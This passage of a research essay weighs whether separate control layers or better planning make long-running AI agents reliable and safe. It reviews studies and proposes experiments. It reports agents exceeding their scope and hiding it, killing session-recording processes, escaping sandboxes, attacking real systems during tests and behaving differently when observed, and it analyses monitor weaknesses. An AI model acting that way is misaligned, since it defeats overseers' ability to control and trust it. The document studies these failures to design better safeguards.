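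The broadest collection is METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), which lists 44 cases. METR began it for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent exceeded its scope and took steps to avoid detection or conceal what it had done.

The collection includes only cases where an agent deliberately acted against its user's intention, so it leaves out agents that forgot a limit or never received one. METR picked 18 of the cases from its own tests because they seemed the most interesting. Another 21 come from the system cards Anthropic publishes about its models, and that number may be large because of Anthropic's openness. The 44 cases establish that agents have repeatedly overridden limits on purpose, but they can't show what share of all breaches were deliberate.

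METR also found that none of the agents in this collection had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. But monitoring can catch a problem late. At AISI, general security monitoring flagged the unsanctioned activity on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff then stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI believes a monitor built to watch the evaluation as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

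## Do separate control layers help when they are measured?

A control layer can help an agent finish more tasks or limit the damage the agent does along the way, and it may do one without the other. When Rahman and colleagues audited their collection of agent runs for safety, they found 65 unsafe actions, some in runs that the benchmark scored as solved. None of the actions was necessary for the task, and three quarters were irreversible. In one solved run, the agent killed the process that was recording its session. A control layer could raise the score on such a benchmark without preventing any of these actions.

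Estimates of what controls could have caught, like those for the 95 failed runs, came from reading records afterward. A few teams have instead added or changed a control layer and measured the effect. Three measured success and one measured harm.

### Keeping the plan outside the model

*StateM* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) moved an agent's plan out of the model's context and into a separate program. The plan is a file that divides a job into phases, such as planning, execution, review and handover, and lists the conditions for leaving each one. The agent works freely within a phase. To move on, it runs a command and the program checks the conditions. If they all hold, the program records the move and shows the agent its instructions for the next phase; otherwise, the agent stays in the phase and has to fix the problem. The agent can look up where it was if it restarts or the harness shortens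 its context.

In one Terminal-Bench task, an agent must set up a web server that updates when someone uploads files through the version-control program Git. GPT-5.5 could configure each part but failed all five attempts because it didn't reliably check that the parts worked together. With StateM, it couldn't submit its work until it had copied the repository, changed a file, uploaded the change and fetched the resulting page, and it succeeded in all five attempts.

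The overall results vary a lot with the model and the tasks:

| Model and tasks | Without StateM | With StateM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 83.1% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.9% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash, same plan file | 82.7% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash, adapted plan file | 82.7% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, new BusinessBench tasks | 84.4% | 85.8% |

The 95.3% score is 424 successes in 445 trials, calculated before reviewers had settled which ones count. Qin and colleagues accept that four should not count. Scoring all nine trials flagged for possible cheating as failures gives 93.3%. The two GPT baselines on Terminal-Bench are published results rather than new runs with the same version of the agent software. The costs may also differ. The submission lists a model cost of $1,062.95 for the 95.3% run, while a public run of the same model at another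 reasoning setting cost $574.68 and scored 83.4% before review and 76.2% after. The DeepSeek evaluation cost only about $15, plus $37 to adapt the plan file.

A larger doubt is that the team developed the plan file by studying failures on Terminal-Bench itself. They barred it from using hidden tests or task names, but acknowledge that it could still come to reflect the benchmark's quirks. In the DNA insertion tasks, for example, the checker favors the leftmost of several valid positions, which the task description doesn't mention. Repeated feedback could build this preference into the plan file, and one of these tasks went from no successes to five out of five.

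BusinessBench, a set of business and software tasks, is a fairer test because the team stopped editing its plan files before trying them on new tasks. The gain from StateM was 5.6 percentage points on the tasks used for development but only 1.3 on the new ones, or 0.55 when every task family counts equally. Each task ran once with StateM and once without, so a difference this small could be chance. Among the families, budget approvals improved by 12.2 points, while software refactoring fell by 2.8 and online stock management by 3.7. Qin and colleagues think the checks in the last two covered the wrong things. An external plan therefore seems to help when its author already knows where the work tends to go wrong.

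StateM can also send an agent back to work when it tries to stop early, unless something outside the agent's control is blocking it. This may well raise the completion rate. But the OpenAI model that found a way out of its sandbox had also kept going where earlier models gave up. Qin and colleagues didn't measure whether StateM makes agents more likely to exceed their authority.

### One model in several harnesses

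In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a general reason why outside machinery should help. They argue that reliability on long tasks is a property of the closed loop formed by the model and the harness that feeds results back to it. The model sees only what the harness gives it, so the harness controls how quickly important information drops out of view, whether anything checks progress, and how many steps pass between detecting a problem and telling the model about it. They say that a better model makes fewer mistakes but that what happens after a mistake still depends on the harness.

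That last claim is too strong, because the response to an error also depends on the model. In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, models that reasoned before answering stayed accurate after a history of wrong answers, while others got worse.

Public scores vary with the harness. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The six leading models differed by only 4.9 points in the standard harness. But these harnesses differ in many ways at once, so Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment, testing three models in three harnesses on 100 real software bugs, twice each.

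| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. The team calculated that the harness accounted for 7.8 times as much variance as the model. The ratio is this large partly because they chose models with nearly equal scores and harnesses that ranged from deliberately bare to elaborate. A test of three models of very different ability in three good harnesses could easily give the opposite result.

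The gains from one harness to the next are more informative for the dispute. The improved harness shortens the context, offers fewer tools, gives clearer error messages and retries after temporary faults. These ordinary repairs, which the decomposition view recommends, added 4.8 points on average. The full harness also checks each step and the output, detects repeated actions and can return the agent to a saved state. These additions, which bring it closer to a separate layer, added another 5.2 points. The two kinds of change helped about equally, although the gain from the second ranged from 9 points for GLM-5.1 to 1.5 points for Kimi K2.6, where the difference is only one or two tasks per run.

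The ordinary repairs also saved money. Across the three models, the runs cost $71 in the minimal harness, $66 in the improved one and $78 in the full one. The full harness also took about 60% longer than the improved one. Because it introduced all its checks together, we can't tell which were worth the extra cost.

### Choosing among finished runs

A control layer can raise success without intervening in a run. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small language model, to find mistakes in the records of agents' work. They gave Scout several finished attempts at each task and kept the one it rated most likely to be correct.

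Having Scout choose among several attempts raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%. The rate rose from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and from 50.1% to 53.2% on BixBench, which tests the analysis of biological data. Much larger general models chose less well from the same attempts (Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.3% on Terminal-Bench), so Scout's training added to the benefit of having several attempts. Most of its training runs involved terminal work, which may explain why it gained most there. On SWE-bench Verified, the best single agent in the comparison scored 76.8%, only 1.2 points below Scout.

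The method takes a lot of computation because the agent has to do each job several times. It made five attempts per job on Terminal-Bench, about three on SWE-bench Verified and sixteen on BixBench. The method also works only where a discarded attempt does no damage. It suits writing a program, where the extra versions can be deleted, but not paying a supplier, where every attempt sends money. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a verifier like Scout could warn an agent as soon as it makes a mistake, but they haven't tested it on unfinished runs.

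### Stop functions that let actions through

Agent frameworks, the toolkits that developers use to build harnesses, usually include functions for requiring a person's approval, cancelling a run or setting a time limit. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested what these functions enforce in six frameworks, including LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Five of the six can ask for approval before an action, but in all five another action could go ahead during the wait, when a user would reasonably expect the run to do nothing consequential.

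Suppose an agent decides, in a single step, to delete a customer's account and to email the customer that the account is gone. The deletion needs approval, so the framework pauses it, but the email is on a parallel branch that keeps running. By the time a person rejects the deletion, the customer has already read the email.

Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph to see which actions take effect while a run waits for approval. All 577 actions that ran in parallel with the approval request, in the same step, took effect during the pause. None of the 363 actions that came after the request on the same branch did. The pause function blocks the actions placed after it, so a careful developer can avoid the problem, but its name suggests that the whole run stops.

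Other stop functions had similar gaps. In LangGraph, resuming a run after approval could repeat an action the agent had taken just before the pause. In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread could finish after the user was told the run had been cancelled.

Khan's fix is SoundGate, a separate program that every tool action must pass through before it takes effect. It holds each action until someone approves it, keeps blocking rejected actions, releases each action only once and blocks anything from a cancelled run. Khan tested it with four models in LangGraph, 300 runs each. With SoundGate, no action took effect during the approval pause. Without it, this happened in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model.

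This gap is real, but it may rarely affect today's agents. The 215 runs don't show how often it would occur in ordinary work, because Khan chose three tasks that tend to make models request several actions at once and put the approval and the consequential action on parallel branches of the workflow. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks that Khan did not write, the two models tested never put an action that needed approval in the same batch as a harmless lookup. GPT-4o did request two consequential actions together in 9 of the 52 batches that contained a consequential action.

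SoundGate doesn't seem to reduce agents' success much. Agents completed τ-bench tasks through it without having any legitimate action refused, and it added about a millisecond to each action. However, its guarantee holds only if every action passes through it, and a developer might forget to connect a tool. Khan's answer is to have the operating system block tools from contacting anything except SoundGate, so that an unconnected tool fails visibly. SoundGate also enforces people's decisions without checking whether they are right, so it lets a bad payment through if someone approves it.

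Khan also tried the established workflow engine Temporal as an alternative. It prevented repeated actions after a restart, but a parallel action still took effect while the workflow waited for approval, and Temporal's documentation contains no guarantee against this. A framework could prevent this itself by running consequential actions one at a time or adding its own check before each one. Khan prefers an outside program because a company can install it without waiting for every framework to change. Khan's results are strong evidence that a check is needed, but weaker evidence that it has to be outside the framework.

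### The price of false alarms

SoundGate follows fixed rules, so it has few chances to misjudge an action. A monitor that has to decide whether an agent is misbehaving will sometimes interrupt good work, and on a long run it gets many opportunities. If each check wrongly fires with probability *f*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

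With one check per step and a false alarm rate of 1%, about 99% of 500-step runs would be interrupted at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰), and the average run would have five false alarms. At 0.1%, 39% of runs would still be interrupted. To interrupt no more than 5% of runs, the rate has to be about 0.01% per check, or one false alarm in 10,000 checks.

False alarms probably aren't independent, because an unusual but legitimate task may trigger the monitor repeatedly. In that case, fewer runs would be interrupted, but some would be stopped many times. The average would still be five alarms per run at a 1% false-alarm rate.

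Even a monitor that reached the 5% target would mostly interrupt harmless runs if harmful ones are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs are harmful and the monitor catches 9. It also interrupts about 50 of the 990 harmless runs, so only 9 of its 59 interruptions (15%) are justified. People who keep seeing false alarms may start to approve everything without reading it.

Current models are far from the accuracy this requires. Rahman and colleagues asked several of them whether finished software runs had gone wrong. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failed runs, but its published precision implies that it also flagged about 55% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only about 17% of the correct runs but missed two thirds of the failures. The models were looking for mistakes rather than harm. A monitor built for one kind of misconduct may do better, but OpenAI reported no false alarm rate for its replay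 of past incidents.

A team can reduce the number of runs interrupted by false alarms by checking fewer steps. If only 10 of the 500 steps affect anything outside the agent's sandbox and the monitor checks only those, a 1% false-alarm rate per check interrupts about 10% of runs. The harm from each false alarm also depends on how the system responds. If the agent only has to run another test, it loses a few seconds, but if the run has to wait for a person, it may lose a night's work. A layer meant to raise the success rate can therefore remain useful with many more false alarms than one that calls for human approval.

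### Is an outside planner just better planning?

Supporters of the decomposition view could object that none of this requires a new category. StateM's conditions for leaving a phase work much like PLANEX's preconditions, Scout tests finished work, and shortening the context is memory management. Any improvement in agents' success from these components would then come from better planning, testing and memory, as the decomposition view predicts.

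This objection is largely right for the control layers that raise success rates. It is less convincing where an agent may misjudge its own work or exceed its authority, because then it matters who controls the check.

A control layer counts as separate if it has its own information and authority to stop the agent, and doesn't rely on the agent's account of its actions. Suppose an agent says that it has backed up a database and asks to delete the original. A reviewer that reads only this message has no more information than the agent. A separate layer would look for the backup itself and try to open it. It would also hold the password needed for the deletion, so that the agent couldn't ignore a warning and delete the database anyway. Even a layer that meets all three criteria can miss the same things as the agent if it is built on a similar model.

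| Layer | Own information? | Own authority to stop? | Independent of the agent's account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| StateM | Partly, through tests that it runs itself | Over moves between phases, but not over single actions | Partly, since some conditions only ask the agent to confirm that it did the work |
| Full harness | Partly, through its checks on output and repeated actions | Yes, it can return the agent to a saved state | Partly, since it also uses self-checks |
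| Scout | No, it reads the record of the run | No, it chooses after the runs have ended | Partly, since the record includes results from the environment as well as the agent's reasoning |
| SoundGate | Yes, it keeps its own record of approvals and cancellations | Yes, over every action that passes through it | Yes, if the developer's code identifies each action correctly |

The criteria don't require the layer to be new. Khan describes SoundGate as a reference monitor, a single small program that checks every attempt to use a protected resource. This is an old idea in computer security. SoundGate also relies on idempotency keys, as banks do.

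The layers that measurably improved success only partly meet the criteria, so their gains are weak evidence of whether independence helps. StateM could become more independent without changing its basic design. Qin and colleagues currently let each user decide which parts of the plan file the agent can edit. A team could lock the whole file and replace every condition that the agent confirms for itself with a test that the program runs.

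## What experiments would decide between the two views?

Several control layers have raised agents' success rates, but supporters of either view can cite those gains as evidence, because nobody compared the layers with better planning at the same cost. Five kinds of experiment could decide between the views. Existing studies have run parts of each, but none seems to have run any in full.

### Test 1: Forecast long runs from short ones

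If long runs fail through ordinary faults, a team should be able to predict how often they fail from an agent's errors on short tasks. To test this, the team would measure how often the agent makes fatal planning, tool-use and memory errors on short tasks, then publish a failure forecast for longer tasks before running them.

Suppose an agent's fatal error rates per step, measured in short tests, are 0.4% for planning, 0.3% for tool use and 0.3% for memory. The total is 1%, so the agent should succeed in about 37% of 100-step runs. If it succeeds in 35%, the result fits the decomposition view. If it succeeds in only 20%, the real error rate was about 1.6% per step, and the short tests missed more than a third of it. One such gap proves little, since the long tasks may just be harder. If the separate-layer view is right, the gap will recur with other models and tasks.

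The team should vary one kind of length at a time, using the three that Chen and colleagues distinguish (steps, context and stored memory). Some short tasks should also begin with a long history that contains mistakes, because a model's own errors can make new ones more likely. If the gap disappears once the short tests include such histories, the result is consistent with the decomposition view, because short tests can measure the fault they had missed.

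Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) come closest to an experiment that would decide between the two views, in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* They gave six models short tests of planning, tool coordination and failure detection, then tried to use the scores to predict the models' success on customer-service tasks. The scores added only 0.002 to the share of variation explained. This is weak evidence against the decomposition view, because the tool test was too easy to separate the models and the customer-service runs averaged only about seven tool calls.

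Albayaydh and colleagues report that accuracy on single tool calls doesn't predict success on tasks with several dependent calls. Compounding errors may explain this, since an agent that gets each call right 95% of the time should fail about 40% of ten-call tasks. An experiment therefore has to compare the observed failure rate on such tasks with the rate forecast from single-call accuracy.

Forecasts based on an agent's short-task errors should also beat a baseline that uses only features of the task, to show that they do more than identify hard tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite one such predictor, which makes its prediction before the agent starts and scores 0.841 on unseen software bugs (guessing would score 0.5).

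Short tests may reveal a good deal about harmful behaviour. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety scenarios, examined 170 unsafe runs and found that in 93 of them the first unsafe act came within two turns. The other 77 became unsafe later, and the study doesn't show whether short tests would have predicted them.

### Test 2: Cross better planning with an outside layer

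This test needs four groups of runs, with and without better planning and execution, and with and without an outside control layer. The improved agent would get the familiar remedies, such as preconditions on tools and a shared budget. The layer would have its own information and the power to stop the agent. These success rates are invented:

| | Standard agent | Better planning and execution |
|---|---|---|
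| No outside layer | 60% | 70% |
| Outside layer | 70% | 70% or 80% |

If the last cell is 70%, the layer only made up for poor planning, as the decomposition view predicts. If it is 80%, the layer catches failures that better planning does not prevent, which favours the separate-layer view.

All four groups need the same amount of computation, so those without the layer should use the difference for something useful. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under fixed budgets and found that dividing the budget between tasks by difficulty worked better than stopping runs that looked likely to fail. Stopping runs early helped only when a monitor could tell failed from successful attempts at the same task with a score of roughly 0.84 to 0.93, whereas early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55.

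Experiments should score success and harm separately. In the customer-service study, Zhang, Xu and Chen gave some agents a prewritten plan and others the same number of shuffled words. The plan raised the success rate by 7.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 1.2 to 13.4. In another group, a checker read the end of each finished conversation and rejected 61% of the wrong results, along with 17% of the correct ones. The plan was worth more than the checker if accepting a wrong result cost $2, but less if it cost $200.

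No group in the study received just the plan and the checker. The only group with both also had memory, repair and tool-routing components, and its runs cost about five times as much as the basic agent's. The checker used the same model as the agent and couldn't see the database. Because it ran only after the work was finished, it could stop a company from relying on a wrong result but not from sending a mistaken refund.

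Two other studies measured harm more directly. *RAIL Guard* (2026) ran four models on 400 scenarios each, and 10.6% of the unguarded runs included an unsafe tool call. Checking calls before they ran reduced that share significantly, while task completion stayed at about 70% to 71%. *AgentGuard* (2026) added learned rules to a coding agent, and the rules caused it to leave harmless work undone in 55 of 300 runs. Neither study shows what better planning would have achieved.

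### How many runs the second test needs

Suppose a team wants to tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one. It accepts a 5% risk of a false positive, counting errors in either direction, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. These choices give the constants 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the number of runs per group:

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

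With *p*₁ = 0.6, *p*₂ = 0.7 and their average *p̄* = 0.65, *n* is about 356, or 712 runs for two groups.

The four-group test also asks whether the layer helps less once planning improves. This difference between two differences is called an interaction:

(both − better planning only) − (layer only − neither).

In the table, the interaction is −10 points if the last cell is 70% and zero if it is 80%. The estimate combines four uncertain rates instead of two, which roughly doubles its variance. Detecting a 10-point interaction therefore takes about 712 runs per cell, or 2,848 in total. A 5-point interaction would take about four times as many.

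If each run lasts eight hours, 2,848 runs take 22,784 hours, which is about 2.6 years for one agent or nine and a half days for 100 agents in parallel. At an assumed $20 per run, the computation costs about $57,000. Expert time may limit the experiment more than computation does. If an expert needs half an hour to check each run for success and harm, the checking takes 1,424 hours, or about 36 working weeks.

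A smaller version would compare only the two cells with better planning. Distinguishing 70% from 80% takes about 290 runs in each cell. But if both cells came out at 70%, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 7 points either way, so the layer might have a modest benefit that the test missed.

Rare harms need far more runs. Showing that a layer halves a 2% rate of harm takes about 2,300 runs per group.

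These figures also assume that runs are independent. Giving every group the same tasks cancels out much of the variation in difficulty. But repeating a few tasks many times is much less useful than adding tasks, because a layer may help on some tasks and not others. Zhang, Xu and Chen simulated a study of one model with 23 tasks and three attempts at each. The simulated study detected a true effect of about 7 points only 14% of the time, and doubling the number of tasks raised this to 18%. Their own comparison pooled four models and used a looser standard, but a small study that finds no effect is weak evidence for either view.

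### Test 3: Compare successive models

A team could run several generations of one developer's models in the same harness, with the same tasks and permissions, and measure their planning ability on separate tasks. If a type of failure becomes less common as planning improves, that fits the decomposition view. If it stays as common or becomes more so, that suggests better planning isn't the remedy, especially if the agent knew the limit it broke.

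The existing evidence is mixed. *AgentCanary* (2026), which tests agents in working software environments, reports that stronger models cause fewer safety failures themselves, though they still cause some. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) also found that more capable models were generally safer, with the leading models averaging 71 to 75 points and the weakest 63 to 68.

But in *RAIL Guard*, GPT-5.3 made unsafe tool calls in 16.8% of runs, compared with 8.0% for the earlier GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.3 did better when judged on its text. In *LiveClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of assistant tasks, the most capable model scored 51.3 on safety and two others scored about 59. That comparison rests on 12 cases, and the score also gives credit for completing the task. *FORTIS* (2026), which tests whether agents take more privileges than they need, concludes that scale "redistributes failure". *Agent Meltdowns*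 (2026) studied unsafe reactions to harmless errors that an agent might meet in ordinary work. It found signs that more capable models may react worse, but it had few runs from models outside the GPT-5 family.

Most of these comparisons use models from different developers, so the models differ in training as well as ability. The two GPT models come closest to the test, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

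The team would also have to count opportunities for harm. Suppose an older model reaches a sandbox limit in 20 of 100 runs and breaks through in 10, while a newer model reaches it in 80 of 100 and breaks through in 20. The number of breaches has doubled, although the newer model is half as likely to break through when it reaches the limit. A company deciding how much protection to buy needs the total number of breaches. The rate per opportunity better measures whether the model's restraint is improving.

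### Test 4: Fix the categories, then bring new incidents

Supporters of the decomposition view would write down their fault categories, with a remedy for each, before the incidents happen. Annotators who don't know what the study is testing would then independently sort new incidents into those categories or "none of these". Finally, engineers would rerun each task with and without the matching remedy.

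The decomposition view predicts that few failures will fall outside planning, tool use and execution, and that the remedies for those problems will usually work. Supporters of separate layers can accept that most failures fit these categories, but they would expect many of the remedies to fail.

The HORIZON team sorted seven known OpenClaw incidents into its own categories, without using blind annotators or testing remedies. The list of categories should be fixed before the test, as the Villanova study shows. When Wang and colleagues tried the first version of their list on 20 runs, they found 14 points where its vocabulary didn't fit and resolved them mostly by adding a value or a rule. This is a sensible way to develop a list, but almost any list can be made to fit that way.

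The same study suggests that finding the right remedy for a failure will be harder than categorizing it. Faults under each of ten common symptom labels had entered in at least four different combinations of stage and affected state, and some labels covered eleven combinations.

A good fit would mean little if the categories were loose enough to fit almost anything. To check for this, the team could have other annotators sort the same incidents using a list of equal length written for mistakes in human offices. If the incidents fit that list just as well, the original fit doesn't support the decomposition view. Even if all of 100 incidents fit the original list, the true share of misfits could still be about 3%.

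### Test 5: Let the actions reach shared systems

None of the 95 runs in the Villanova study changed a shared system, so Wang and colleagues suggest studying lasting effects with customer-service or simulated-company tasks, or by introducing faults deliberately.

A team could run such an experiment without harming anyone by building a private copy of a company's mail, payment and code systems, with other agents or volunteers using them. Nobody would be allowed to restore a system during a run. An independent log would record every effect, and the team would measure the damage that remained after the agent and its controls had done all they could. The team would then rerun the failed tasks with different controls.

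If the decomposition view is right, agents with ordinary permissions, idempotency keys and compensating actions will do little damage. The separate-layer view implies that they will still do serious damage unless something examines the whole run before releasing an action.

The tests on simulated services by Li and by Sah and colleagues come closest to deciding between the two views, but they focused on repeated or half-finished operations. The researchers didn't trace how an agent's mistaken belief early in a long run leads to a lasting effect much later.

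### What blocks these tests

Undisclosed harnesses make it hard to know what a study compared. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites a gap of nearly 48 points between two harnesses running the same model, o4-mini. *GuardianAgentBench* found differences of at most 2 or 3 points between three agent frameworks, perhaps because they ran much the same loop, but readers need the full configuration to check. Model versions can be missing too. Zhang, Xu and Chen couldn't recover the exact versions of the hosted models they had tested, so even a team with their code might not reproduce their results.

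Companies also hold most of the incident records and decide which to publish, so the classification test could end up with a sample of unusually dramatic or flattering cases. An outside team could apply the fixed categories to the records inside each company and publish only the counts. METR has already examined transcripts inside OpenAI, so this kind of access is possible if the company consents.

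When annotators disagree, some labels are probably wrong, and wrong labels make real differences look smaller. Suppose a remedy works 10 points more often on planning failures than on others, but annotators mislabel a fifth of each group. If the groups are equal in size, the measured difference falls to 6 points, and detecting it takes nearly three times as many runs. The effect of a control may be easier to judge than the cause of a failure. In *AgentGuard*, three reviewers classified the control's effects as beneficial, neutral or adverse, with an agreement of 0.81.

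Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. They might follow rules more carefully, or attack real systems that they mistake for part of an exercise, as one agent apparently did in the UK institute's tests. A company could reduce this problem by randomly assigning low-risk jobs in ordinary use to agents with and without the new layer. It couldn't responsibly remove protection from high-risk jobs for an experiment, so the failures that matter most would still have to be studied in simulations.

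### When both sides would buy the same component

Some results would leave the two sides disagreeing only about what to call the fix. For example, a program that tracks the weekly spending total might prevent most harm in the second test. One side would call this better execution and the other would call it a control layer, but both would tell the company to install it. The same applies if the first test finds a gap that disappears when a program outside the model stores the agent's notes with their sources.

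Experiments on agents that overstep a known limit might also fail to decide between the two views. Even if such failures increase as agents become more capable, the best remedy might be a small program that checks every action against a list of permissions, which each side could count as its own kind of solution.

The sides can avoid part of this by agreeing beforehand how to classify each component. Permissions, counters, keys and tests could all count as familiar remedies, wherever they run. The separate layer would then be a judge that reads the whole run and can stop it for reasons no written rule covers. If the judge prevents substantial harm that the familiar remedies miss, at the same cost and without stopping much good work, that would be evidence against the substance of the decomposition view, not just its terminology. If the judge adds nothing to the familiar remedies, a company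 could leave it out.
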